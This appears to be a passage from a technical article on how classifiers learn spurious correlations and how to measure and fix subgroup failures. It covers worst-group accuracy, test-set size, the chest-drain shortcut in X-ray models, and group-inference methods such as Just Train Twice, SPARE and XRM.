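To find out how often this happens, the researchers trained the same model repeatedly, changing only small details such as the random seed. In one experiment on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 and fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on far more images. They tested every copy on ordinary ImageNet images, digitally altered versions of them, and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings.

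| Test images | ResNet-50: mean accuracy (standard deviation) | BiT: mean accuracy (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The copies of ResNet-50 were almost equally accurate on ordinary images, but on pixelated images their accuracy varied more than 20 times as much. Accuracy on ordinary images poorly predicted which copies would do better on the altered images. Two copies of ResNet-50 gave different answers for 16% of the ordinary images and 51% of the ObjectNet images.

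These tests show that models with equal scores can differ, but they do not isolate a particular proxy, so they do not show that any model neglected a minority. D'Amour and colleagues came closer in an experiment with BERT. They pretrained five copies and fine-tuned each one 20 times to work out which person a pronoun refers to. All 100 models were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate. The researchers then changed the gender of pronouns that could refer to a person named by profession, and measured how much each model's answer shifted. The correlation between these shifts and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Some models therefore relied on gender stereotypes much more than others, and a developer could not have known this from their ordinary scores.

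### Making the missing cases

The pronoun experiment is a contrastive test, which changes one part of an input and checks whether the output changes. D'Amour and colleagues also describe shifted tests, which use altered inputs or a different source, and stratified tests, which score parts of an existing test set separately. Stratified tests work only if the set already contains exceptions to the correlation. If there are none, a developer needs a shifted or contrastive test.

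A simple shifted test uses data from different equipment. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a network that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina, then tested them on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. Performance varied more between copies on these images than on the standard test set, even allowing for the smaller number of images (287 against 3,712). However, a new camera may change several things at once, so this result does not show which cue the networks relied on.

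Contrastive tests are more specific. If a developer pastes the same bird onto photos of a forest and a lake and the model changes its answer, one of the two answers must be wrong. The developer doesn't need to know the species to see this, so the test can be run on unlabelled images. But a model that gives the same wrong answer both times will pass, so the developer still needs labels to measure accuracy.

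Editing can also make an image harder to classify for reasons unrelated to the proxy. One control is to make the same kind of edit without breaking the correlation. Waterbirds includes this control because its makers cut out and pasted every bird, including those on the expected background.

A newer benchmark uses generated images to test models that answer questions about pictures. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, started with 11,225 benchmark questions that GPT-4o had answered incorrectly. GPT-4o and then human annotators picked out 194 errors that seemed to come from a misleading cue. For example, an umbrella might lead a model to say that it is raining when the picture shows sunshine. For each of these questions, an image generator made ten pictures with the cue and ten without it, all with the same correct answer. People checked the pictures against their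 descriptions.

The researchers kept the 124 questions on which at least one of three models was at least 30 points less accurate with the cue than without it. On the pictures with the cue, OpenAI's o3 was right 50.0% of the time, compared with 85.5% on other questions from the same benchmarks. GPT-4o scored 47.0% and 82.7%, and random guessing would have scored 40.7%. The gap was between 30 and 50 points for all 15 models tested. None of these models is newer than spring 2025, so the figures are weak evidence about the leading systems of 2026.

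The gaps probably also overstate the effect of the cues, because they compare generated pictures with real ones and because of how the researchers selected the questions. If a cue had no effect and a model was right on half of all pictures, a test with only ten pictures of each kind would still show the model doing at least 30 points worse with the cue about 13% of the time. With three such models making independent errors, at least one would show a gap that large about 35% of the time. In fact 64% of the questions passed, so chance alone probably doesn't explain this, but it may have let some ineffective cues through. Scoring the models on new pictures for the chosen questions, with and without the cue, would remove the bias from selecting questions this way.

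### Average and worst-group accuracy

A test set can contain exceptions and still hide the failure if the exceptions have little weight in the score. The next table shows the accuracy that Bayat and colleagues reported for ordinary ERM models chosen with and without group labels in the validation set. In both cases, they used the true groups to calculate worst-group test accuracy.

| Dataset | Average / worst group, with group labels for validation | Average / worst group, without them |
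|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% / 72.6% | 83.5% / 66.4% |
| CelebA | 95.6% / 47.2% | 95.4% / 54.3% |
| MultiNLI | 82.4% / 67.9% | 82.1% / 67.9% |
| CivilComments | 83.1% / 69.5% | 81.3% / 67.2% |

On CelebA, a model that is right on 95.6% of the test images can be wrong on more than half of the images in one group. Simple arithmetic shows how little the average guarantees. If average accuracy is *A* and a group makes up a share π of the test set, accuracy on that group is at least

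$$1-\frac{1-A}{\pi}$$

Blond men make up about 0.9% of CelebA's test images. A model with 95.6% average accuracy misclassifies 4.4% of the images, which could include every blond man. Waterbirds on land make up 1.17% of the Waterbirds training set. On a test set with the same mix, average accuracy would have to reach 99.88% to guarantee 90% accuracy on that group.

Choosing by average accuracy can also favor the model with lower worst-group accuracy. *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* reports an ERM result on CelebA with 83.4% average accuracy and 78.7% worst-group accuracy, with training settings selected by worst-group validation accuracy. A developer who compared averages would prefer the model with 95.6% average accuracy, although its worst-group accuracy is more than 31 points lower.

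Weighting every group equally when averaging test accuracy is a partial remedy. The average for Kumar's Waterbirds model falls from about 97.0% to 82.1%, which would alert a developer to a problem. But a model with 82.1% accuracy in every group would have the same average, so the developer would need each group's score to distinguish the two models.

Worst-group accuracy does not show how often a positive prediction is correct. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have a disease. One model detects 30 of them and raises 20 false alarms, so its accuracy is 60% on the sick patients and 98% on the healthy ones. Another detects 45 and raises 135 false alarms, so its accuracies are 90% and 86%. The second model has much higher worst-group accuracy, but only 25% of its alarms are correct, compared with 60% of the first model's.

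This trade-off also appears in trained models. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used 20 training methods to train more than 10,000 models on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. On the datasets they plotted, models with higher worst-group accuracy also tended to be more accurate on group-balanced data, but they usually had lower worst-case precision (the lowest share of correct predictions for any predicted class). The researchers consider this especially worrying in medical diagnosis.

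### Labels for the exceptions

Scoring a subgroup separately can make the ranking of models worse if the labels follow the proxy. In the earlier 1,000-case example, most of the subgroup's labels were wrong, and scoring it separately still ranked the worst model first. Constructed tests avoid this problem if their makers decide on the correct answer before making each input and then check that the input matches it, as was done for the umbrella pictures.

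Errors in the spurious attribute's labels cause a different problem, because they put majority cases into the minority's score. If a Waterbirds test set has the same mix as the training set, and the background label is wrong for 1% of the waterbirds, about 11 waterbirds on water would count as waterbirds on land, alongside about 55 correctly labeled ones. With Kumar's accuracies of 93.6% and 57.3% for these groups, the measured accuracy for waterbirds on land would be about 63% instead of 57%. The same error rate inflates the minority's score more when the minority is rarer.

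### How many exceptions are enough

If a model is right on a share *p* of *n* independent test cases, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy extends about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

on either side of the measured value. The table applies this to waterbirds on land at an accuracy of 57.3%. The last column shows how many random images from the training source would be needed to get that many waterbirds on land.

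| Waterbirds on land | 95% interval | Random images needed |
|---|---|---|
| 56 | ±13 points | 4,800 |
| 100 | ±10 points | 8,600 |
| 376 | ±5 points | 32,000 |
| 2,350 | ±2 points | 201,000 |

With a random test set as large as the whole Waterbirds training set, a developer therefore could not distinguish an accuracy of 50% from one of 65% on this group. Halving the interval takes four times as many images. Collecting or constructing 376 exceptions directly is usually much cheaper than labelling 32,000 random images to find them.

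In the balanced Waterbirds test set, roughly 640 of the 5,794 images show waterbirds on land, so the confidence interval for accuracy on this group is about ±4 points. A test set of the same size with the training mix would have only about 68 such images and an interval of ±12 points.

Balancing the test set is even more important when a dataset has more groups. In SpuCoSun, which has 16 groups, each minority group makes up 0.5% of its class, or about 0.125% of the training data. A random test set of 4,012 images would contain about five images from each minority group. The actual test set is the same size but balanced, so it has about 250 from each.

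When there are many groups, the lowest score also tends to underestimate the worst group's true accuracy. If ten groups have 56 test cases each and a model's true accuracy is 80% in all of them, the lowest score will be about 72% on average, purely by chance. A developer might wrongly conclude that the model is less accurate on that subgroup.

D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a network that classifies skin conditions and measured how much accuracy varied between copies for each of several skin types. To check whether noise could explain the variation, they repeatedly shuffled the skin-type labels among the test images and measured it again. For skin type II, with 437 images, noise was a plausible explanation (p = 0.29). For type IV, with 798 images, the variation was larger than in most of the shuffles (p = 0.03). They had only 109 images of type V, too few for a reliable result.

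They describe these findings as exploratory, and the evidence for type IV is weak. They tested four skin types, so if the tests were independent and none of the variation were real, at least one p-value of 0.03 or lower would still appear about 11% of the time. More images of type V, but not of the common skin types, could have shown whether the copies differed on type V.

### Choosing a model without group labels

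Developers also use held-out data to choose training settings and decide when to stop, so the validation set needs to meet the same conditions as the test set. *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* reports that, in its experiments, the worst settings within the recommended ranges gave at most 30% of the worst-group accuracy of the best ones.

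The ERM results of Bayat and colleagues don't clearly show how much worst-group accuracy a developer loses without group labels. It was 6.2 points lower without them on Waterbirds and 2.3 points lower on CivilComments, but the same on MultiNLI and 7.1 points higher on CelebA. These ERM figures have no error bars. The Waterbirds averages of 97.3% and 83.5% also seem to be weighted differently, one by the mix of groups in the training data and the other over the balanced test images. The two sets of figures may therefore come from different experimental setups.

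Yang, Zhang and colleagues made a more direct comparison. They measured performance on the validation set throughout training and used different rules to decide when each run should have stopped. They then compared the worst-group test accuracy under each rule with the accuracy at the best possible stopping point. The table shows how many points of accuracy two of the rules lost.

| Dataset | Highest worst-class accuracy | Highest overall accuracy |
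|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 5.0 | 18.6 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 0.4 | 30.9 |
| CivilComments | 3.2 | 13.7 |
| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays) | 0.9 | 5.1 |
| MIMICNotes (clinical notes) | 0.1 | 19.9 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Average | 1.8 | 15.0 |

Worst-class accuracy requires only the ordinary labels, and on average it came within two points of the ideal rule. Balanced accuracy, the unweighted average of the class accuracies, fell 2.7 points short of it. Results varied between runs, especially on CelebA, where the 5.0-point shortfall has a standard deviation of 6.3 points. But worst-class accuracy did better than overall accuracy on all six datasets, usually by a wide margin.

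Worst-class accuracy is probably most useful when failures are concentrated in one class. A model can have high overall accuracy despite failing on a rare class, but its worst-class accuracy will be low. The measure is much less useful when failures are spread evenly across classes. Suppose two classes are equally large, and 5% of each are exceptions to the proxy. A model that follows the proxy gets 95% in both classes and 0% on the exceptions. A model that gets 94% in every group is far better on the exceptions, but its worst-class accuracy is lower.

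A developer without group labels can also try to infer the groups, but even with correct labels, a group may be too small to measure accuracy precisely. CelebA's validation set contains only about 170 blond men if its mix matches the training set. Suppose a developer compares 16 models that all have a true accuracy of 75% on this group. If their errors were independent, the best model would score about 81% on average. Models tested on the same images often share errors, which reduces this effect, but the best model's validation score will probably still be too high. The developer should therefore report accuracy from a separate test set.

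### Retraining the last layer as a diagnosis

A low worst-group score can mean either that the network failed to learn the core feature or that it learned the feature but gave it too little weight. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, separate these possibilities with deep feature reweighting. Like Hill and colleagues, they replace only the last layer and train the new one on held-out data, but they balance this data by group instead of by class, so the proxy no longer predicts the label. If worst-group accuracy rises sharply, the earlier layers' features must already have contained the information needed to recognise the minority.

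The table gives worst-group accuracy before and after this procedure. The group DRO models used early stopping.

| Dataset | ERM, before → after | Group DRO, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69% → 91% | 91% → 90% |
| CelebA | 44% → 89% | 91% → 91% |
| CivilComments | 61% → 79% | 80% → 77% |
| MultiNLI | 67% → 73% | 74% → 73% |
| Satellite images | 31% → 42% | 33% → 43% |

Before retraining, group DRO did much better than ERM on the first three datasets, but afterwards the two methods were within about two points on all five. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that group DRO mainly improves how the last layer weights the features, not the features themselves. They also found that models stopped early and models trained to the end had similar accuracy after retraining, so a late fall in worst-group accuracy does not necessarily mean that the network has lost the core feature.

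They also found that ordinary accuracy can help predict accuracy on the minority. They trained 78 models on Waterbirds, 78 on CelebA, and 40 each on satellite images and chest X-rays, with many architectures and kinds of pretraining. On Waterbirds and CelebA, ordinary accuracy predicted worst-group accuracy after retraining almost perfectly, and each additional point of ordinary accuracy went with about four more points on the worst group. The relationship was also strong for satellite images ($r^2$ = 0.8) but weak for chest X-rays ($r^2$ = 0.2), where retraining seldom helped much.

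This finding is evidence against dismissing ordinary accuracy altogether, but it applies to choosing a network whose last layer the developer will retrain on balanced data. Before retraining, many Waterbirds models had a worst-group accuracy of around 20% regardless of their ordinary accuracy. On CelebA, the model with the best worst-group accuracy before retraining (51%) had an ordinary accuracy of 95.45%, below the strongest network's 96.2%. The finding is compatible with the experiments of D'Amour and colleagues, who compared copies of one model with nearly identical accuracy. Ordinary accuracy can help a developer choose between architectures of very different quality and still be useless for choosing between copies of the same architecture.

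Retraining the last layer also does not show where the features came from. Izmailov and colleagues took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, trained only a new last layer on balanced Waterbirds data, and got a worst-group accuracy of 88.2%. When they first fine-tuned the whole network on the Waterbirds training set, this rose only to 92.9%. With a stronger pretrained network, fine-tuning raised it from 94.0% to 94.3%. Most of the information about birds therefore came from pretraining, and the researchers advise against using Waterbirds as the main measure of what a network learns.

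A ResNet-50 trained from random weights, with its last layer then retrained, reached a worst-group accuracy of only 56% on Waterbirds but 86% on CelebA, close to the 88% of a pretrained network. CelebA has 34 times as many training images, including 1,387 of blond men, which may have been enough for the network to learn about hair colour despite the proxy. On Waterbirds, the unused bird features seem to come mostly from pretraining.

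Yang, Zhang and colleagues later found limits to the claim that ERM learns good enough features. They compared balancing the data when training the last layer with balancing it when training the rest of the network. Balancing the last layer's data clearly raised worst-group accuracy where the main problem was a spurious correlation or rare classes. It gave no gain where the main problem was rare attributes, though balancing the data for the earlier layers helped slightly there. Neither approach improved on ERM when the test set contained attributes absent from the training data.

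Information can also disappear before it reaches the last layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, trained a new classifier on features selected from every layer and reported significant gains in worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) points out another problem, that a single feature in an image network can respond to both the object and its background. Many of these networks average each feature over the whole image before the last layer, which mixes the two signals even if they came from different places. The new last layer must either keep the feature along with the background signal or lose some information about the object. The method replaces the averaging step with one that learns which parts of the image to use, and retrains it together with the last layer. If retraining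 the last layer alone gives little improvement, a developer can test the earlier features before concluding that the network never learned to recognise the object.

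## Finding the failing subgroup without group labels

The tests described so far work only if a developer knows which cases to score separately, and often nobody knows until a model has failed on them. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) call this problem hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. A label such as "lung cancer" covers several visibly different kinds of case, and a model can fail on one of them while its overall score stays high.

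### The chest drain

ChestX-ray14 is a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, labelled for 14 findings. One of these is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, which doctors commonly treat by inserting a chest drain. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had a radiologist review the mistakes of a classifier trained on this collection. Many of the collapsed lungs the classifier had missed were in patients without a drain. The radiologist then recorded which pneumothorax images in the test set showed a drain, so that the team could score the classifier separately on images with and without one.

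| Pneumothorax images | AUC | Share of positive predictions that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | – |
| With a drain | 0.94 | 90% |
| Without a drain | 0.77 | 60% |

AUC here measures how well the classifier ranks images with a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) above those without. Based on these figures, the classifier seems to have been partly detecting the treatment. That makes it least reliable for untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis because a pneumothorax can be fatal without treatment but is usually harmless once treated.

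About 80% of the pneumothorax images in the test set showed a drain. If all three AUCs used the same images of patients without pneumothorax, the overall AUC should be about 0.91, so the published numbers may come from slightly different samples. The gap between 0.94 and 0.77 is too large for this discrepancy to matter much.

*Slicing Through Bias* (2024) links drains to a performance gap between men and women in a second X-ray collection, CheXpert. A pneumothorax classifier performed significantly differently for the two sexes on the natural mix of images (p < 0.001), but not when the researchers balanced the data by drain (p > 0.1). A developer scoring the model by sex would have found a real gap but not its main cause.

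The labels may also contribute to the problem. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that the ChestX-ray14 labels came from radiology reports, and that some images taken after treatment carry a positive label. If the lung had already re-expanded in some of these images, the drain predicts the recorded label better than it predicts a collapsed lung.

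Reviewing mistakes works only if the reviewer notices what the mistakes have in common, which is hard when the subgroup is rare. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried listing the kinds of case in advance, and found that a hip-fracture classifier detected 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of subtle ones. Such a list leaves out any subgroup its author did not think of.

Their third approach was to cluster the pneumothorax images by the network's internal features and compare the clusters' error rates. Only 17% of the images in the high-error cluster showed a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. A person would still have to look at the two clusters to recognise that drains were the difference. According to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026), clustering can miss some subgroups because training encourages a network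 to ignore variation irrelevant to the label. If a subgroup differs only in how the machine took the image, the internal features may not separate it.

### Mistakes of a briefly trained model

Other methods look for exceptions to the proxy in the training data, then give them more influence in a second round of training. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) looks for them among the training examples that a model gets wrong after training for a limited time. ERM usually fits the proxy first, so many of these examples should be exceptions.

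The method trains a first model on ordinary labelled data for *T* epochs, then collects the training examples that this model misclassifies into an error set. It then trains a second model on data in which each example from the error set appears $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ times and every other example appears once.

On Waterbirds, the error set contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but they made up only 19.1% of it. Calculating from the published figures gives about 257 images in the set, more than half of them waterbirds on water. The proxy gives the right answer for those birds, but the first model still got some wrong, probably because waterbirds are the smaller class. Removing them from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. Replacing each image in the set with a random one from the same group lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points, so the mix of groups mattered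 far more than the particular images.

Across four datasets, Just Train Twice closed an average of 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ERM and group DRO. But the method's success depends on how long the first model trains. On Waterbirds, the final worst-group accuracy was high when the first model trained for 40 to 60 epochs and lower outside that range. If the first model stops too early, its mistakes include many ordinary examples, but if it trains for too long, it memorises the exceptions and makes almost no training errors.

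### Clusters in the first epochs

Yang and colleagues based a method called SPARE on their theory of simplicity bias, which compared the early growth of core and spurious features. SPARE clusters the network's outputs within each class after the first epoch or two, then trains while sampling more often from the smaller clusters.

According to the theory, the spurious feature pushes the outputs for majority examples towards their label early in training. It pushes the outputs for minority examples away from their label if their spurious feature is typical of the other class. The groups separate when the majority groups are so much larger than the minority groups that this difference exceeds the noise. Clustering can also find several minority groups in one class, whereas an error set only divides examples into right and wrong.

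This helps when the data contains more than one proxy. In UrbanCars, a dataset of city and country cars, both the background and a nearby object usually match the type of car. SPARE reached 76.9% worst-group accuracy, compared with 55.8% for Just Train Twice. Just Train Twice found too few of the exceptions and had to give them very large weights, which strengthened whichever proxy was still present among them.

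SPARE has more trouble with proxies that networks learn later. *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* tests this on the two versions of SpuCoSun:

| Worst-group accuracy | Proxy learned early | Proxy learned later |
|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice | 63.5% | 55.8% |
| SPARE | 66.3% | 62.2% |
| Balancing with the true groups | 64.4% | 69.9% |

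The later proxy was easier to correct when the true groups were known, so the first two methods probably scored lower because they inferred the groups badly. Another group-inference method, EIIL, did slightly better with the later proxy (65.9% against 64.4%), so not every method does worse with it.

### Mistakes on the other half of the data

A network can't memorise an example it hasn't trained on. *Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method, XRM, that relies on this. XRM splits the training data randomly in half and trains one network on each half, so every example is new to one of the networks. After training, it flags each example that either network misclassifies, and combines the flag with the class label to form groups.

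If two ordinary networks each classified about half of the new minority examples correctly, many of those examples would end up in the same group as the majority. To prevent this, XRM makes both networks rely more on the proxy. When one network misclassifies an example from the other's half during training, XRM may replace that example's label with the wrong prediction. With two classes, the chance of replacement is 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the probability the network assigns to its prediction. A wrong prediction made with 95% confidence would replace the label 90% of the time.

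Pezeshki and colleagues choose the training settings that change the most labels by the end, so they need no group labels even for validation. Group DRO with XRM's groups reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.1% on Waterbirds and 89.1% on CelebA, slightly above the results with human group labels. XRM's groups did not work equally well with every training method. On CivilComments, cutting all groups to the same size gave 44.6% with XRM's groups, compared with 65.4% when the researchers balanced only the classes.

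XRM assumes that the feature a network learns most easily is the one to avoid. Pezeshki and colleagues show what happens when this assumption is false, using two versions of Colored MNIST. In the training data for both, shape agrees with the label 75% of the time and colour agrees 85% of the time. The intended feature is shape in one version and colour in the other. At test time, the unintended feature agrees with the label only 10% of the time.

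| Intended feature | ERM | XRM with group DRO | Using only the intended feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 37% | 71% | 75% |
| Colour | 85% | 57% | 85% |

The two versions look the same in the pooled training data, so even a better method for finding groups could not choose between them.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, also criticise the assumption that simple features are spurious. Their method instead flags an example if, after training, its internal features are closer to the average for another class than to the average for its own. In their simplified model with two classes and a 5% minority, this separates the groups if the squared strength of the spurious feature is more than about 1.11 times that of the core feature. The spurious feature grew faster above the same threshold in the linear model with two inputs. A weaker spurious feature could still cause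 errors without bringing any example closer to the other class's average.

### Predictions that change under blur

Most of these methods either use measurements taken before the network has fitted the exceptions or hold examples out of training. Kumar instead looks for a signal in a converged model, whose training losses no longer separate the groups. The test blurs each training image with a filter about a tenth of the image's width and flags the image if the predicted class changes. It takes two predictions per image and doesn't require choosing a stopping epoch or score threshold.

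A shared rule, such as classifying by background, should still work after blurring removes fine detail, while memorised details should not. The table compares the share of each Waterbirds group that the blur test flagged with the share that fell in the error set of Just Train Twice. I calculated most of the second column from published ratios, so it is approximate.

| Training group | Flagged by blur | In the error set |
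|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 7.3% | 0.1% |
| Waterbirds on water | 3.5% | 13% |
| Landbirds on water | 70.7% | 37% |
| Waterbirds on land | 69.6% | 87.5% |

The blur test found 70.4% of the minority images. It flagged 462 images, of which 169 were in the minority, a precision of 36.6%. Flagging even a small share of the 3,498 landbirds on land produces more false alarms than there are minority images in the dataset.

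Kumar then split each class into flagged and unflagged images and retrained the network, drawing equally from the four resulting groups. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, while retraining with the true groups raised it to 85.8%. The false alarms weaken the balancing. By my calculation, waterbirds on land make up about 13% of the draws and landbirds on water about 9%, whereas each would make up 25% with the true groups. This may be why accuracy on landbirds on water rose only from 77.8% to 81.0%, while the true groups raised it to 89.7%.

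The memorisation explanation is less certain than the result. Before retraining, the network correctly classified 77.8% of new landbirds on water, so it must have recognised most of them from features that carry over to new images. Yet blur changed its prediction for 70.7% of the training images in that group. Blur may have hidden the bird while leaving the background visible. If so, the test depends on the proxy being coarser than the core feature, and it could fail for a proxy such as a thin chest drain, which blur might erase.

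Kumar reported results for only one dataset and one random seed, did not vary the blur size, and did not compare the method with others under the same conditions. Preliminary experiments suggest that the signal is weaker before convergence.

### Group labels for choosing the settings

Just Train Twice needs no group labels for the training data, but its developers used a validation set with group labels to choose *T*, $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ and other settings. They then measured the effect of choosing by average validation accuracy instead, both for their method and for two related ones. Learning from Failure compares a deliberately biased network with a second one to decide which examples to emphasise, and CVaR DRO trains on the fraction of examples with the highest current loss.

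| Worst-group test accuracy | Waterbirds, chosen by worst group / average | CelebA, chosen by worst group / average |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 75.9% / 62.0% | 64.4% / 36.1% |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% / 44.1% | 77.2% / 24.4% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% / 62.5% | 81.1% / 40.6% |

Average accuracy was higher with longer training and weaker penalties on large weights. Both help a network fit the exceptions, so it no longer makes the mistakes that these methods use to find those exceptions. A developer choosing settings by average accuracy alone would have picked ones that make the method fail.

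The validation set can be small. Just Train Twice still reached 86.9% on Waterbirds with a tenth of the usual validation set, or 119 images, but only 76.0% with a twentieth. Labelling 119 images takes little work, but the developer must already know that the background matters. Pezeshki and colleagues point out that a developer with such labels could also use them to retrain the last layer.

SPARE needs less help because its theory limits the search to the first few epochs. On the standard benchmarks, Yang and colleagues still chose the epoch by comparing the clusters with validation groups. Restricted ImageNet has no group labels, so they inspected the clusters from epochs 2, 4, 6 and 8. At epoch 8 they noticed that the network associated green leaves with insects and misclassified frogs. Training with SPARE's clusters then raised accuracy on the minority of frog images from 80.8% to 92.3%.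 A person's judgement can replace group labels in this way only if the clusters differ visibly.

### Groups that miss the cause

*Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) shows that balancing the training data between two groups to fix a gap between them can make matters worse. Its experiments imitate the chest-drain case, in which patients' sex was related to the gap but drains explained much of it.

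Four datasets, built from digits, chest X-rays, celebrity photographs and online comments, each had a spurious attribute that matched the label in 95% of the examples in one half and 80% in the other. In the X-rays, the spurious attribute was a pacemaker, and the halves were male and female patients. A model that relied on the pacemaker would therefore do better on the sex with the 95% match when tested on data with the same match rates, even if both sexes' images were equally hard to classify.

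Balancing the sexes does not remove this correlation, because the pacemaker still matches the label between 80% and 95% of the time no matter how a developer weights the two halves. Balancing every combination of pacemaker and label lowers the match rate to 50%. The next table shows accuracy on the two halves, averaged over group DRO and resampling.

| Groups used in training | Lower accuracy of the two halves | Gap between the halves |
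|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| The two halves | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
| Random groups | 69.3% | 7.5 points |
| Spurious attribute and label | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
| Spurious attribute, label and half | 79.2% | 2.0 points |

The differences among the first three rows are smaller than the variation between runs. But across four datasets and four training methods, grouping by the two halves lowered overall performance in 10 of 16 experiments and had no effect in four. Grouping by the spurious attribute and label helped even when some group labels were wrong, although the benefit shrank once more than 10% of them were wrong. Splitting useful groups more finely made little difference.

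The results of Just Train Twice also depended on which groups the researchers used to choose its settings. Alloula and colleagues advise against correcting for groups when a developer does not know whether they relate to the cause of the accuracy gap. Their experiments show that a gap between groups is not enough to justify balancing on those groups. Each of their datasets had one known cause, however, so the experiments do not measure how often developers pick the wrong groups in practice.

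### Label errors that look like the rule

All the methods for finding exceptions compare a model's behaviour with the inputs and the recorded labels. If some labels are consistently wrong, a model that has learned the error will agree with them, so the comparison shows no unusual mistakes on those examples.

In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, a recognisable subgroup of 100 has 70 wrong labels. A model that predicts the most common label in that subgroup disagrees with the recorded labels only on the 30 cases that are labelled correctly. Just Train Twice would put those 30 in its error set, and XRM would flag them and might replace their labels with wrong ones. If the model later memorised them, a blur test might show that their predictions are fragile, while the 70 wrong labels would look normal because a shared rule fits them. If all 100 labels were wrong and the model followed them,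 there would be no mistakes to flag.

Giving the flagged cases more weight could help by accident. If each of the 30 correctly labeled cases counted three times, they would outweigh the 70 mislabeled ones, and the model would switch to the right answer. If instead 70 labels were right and 30 wrong, the same method would flag the 30 wrong ones, and the same weight would make the model switch to the wrong answer. The inputs and the pattern of agreement among the recorded labels could be identical in both situations, so a developer could not use any signal computed from them to tell which one applied.

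Waterbirds contains a small version of this problem. The script that matched "tern" in "Western" mislabelled about 100 training images as waterbirds, an estimate based on the change in the share of waterbirds. It then placed most of them on water, where a model that follows the background would predict the same wrong label. A few were placed on land, and a method that emphasises exceptions would push the model harder to classify those as waterbirds.

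Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found label errors in MURA, a collection of limb X-rays labelled normal or abnormal. A radiologist who reread the images found that 92% of fractures had been labelled abnormal, but only 60% of cases of degenerative joint disease. A classifier trained on the original labels had an AUC of 0.76 for degenerative disease, compared with 0.91 overall. Clustering did not reveal the subgroup, which made up 12% of the high-error cluster and 8% of the low-error one. The researchers had clustered only images in the abnormal class, which under the original labels would leave out 40% of the degenerative cases.
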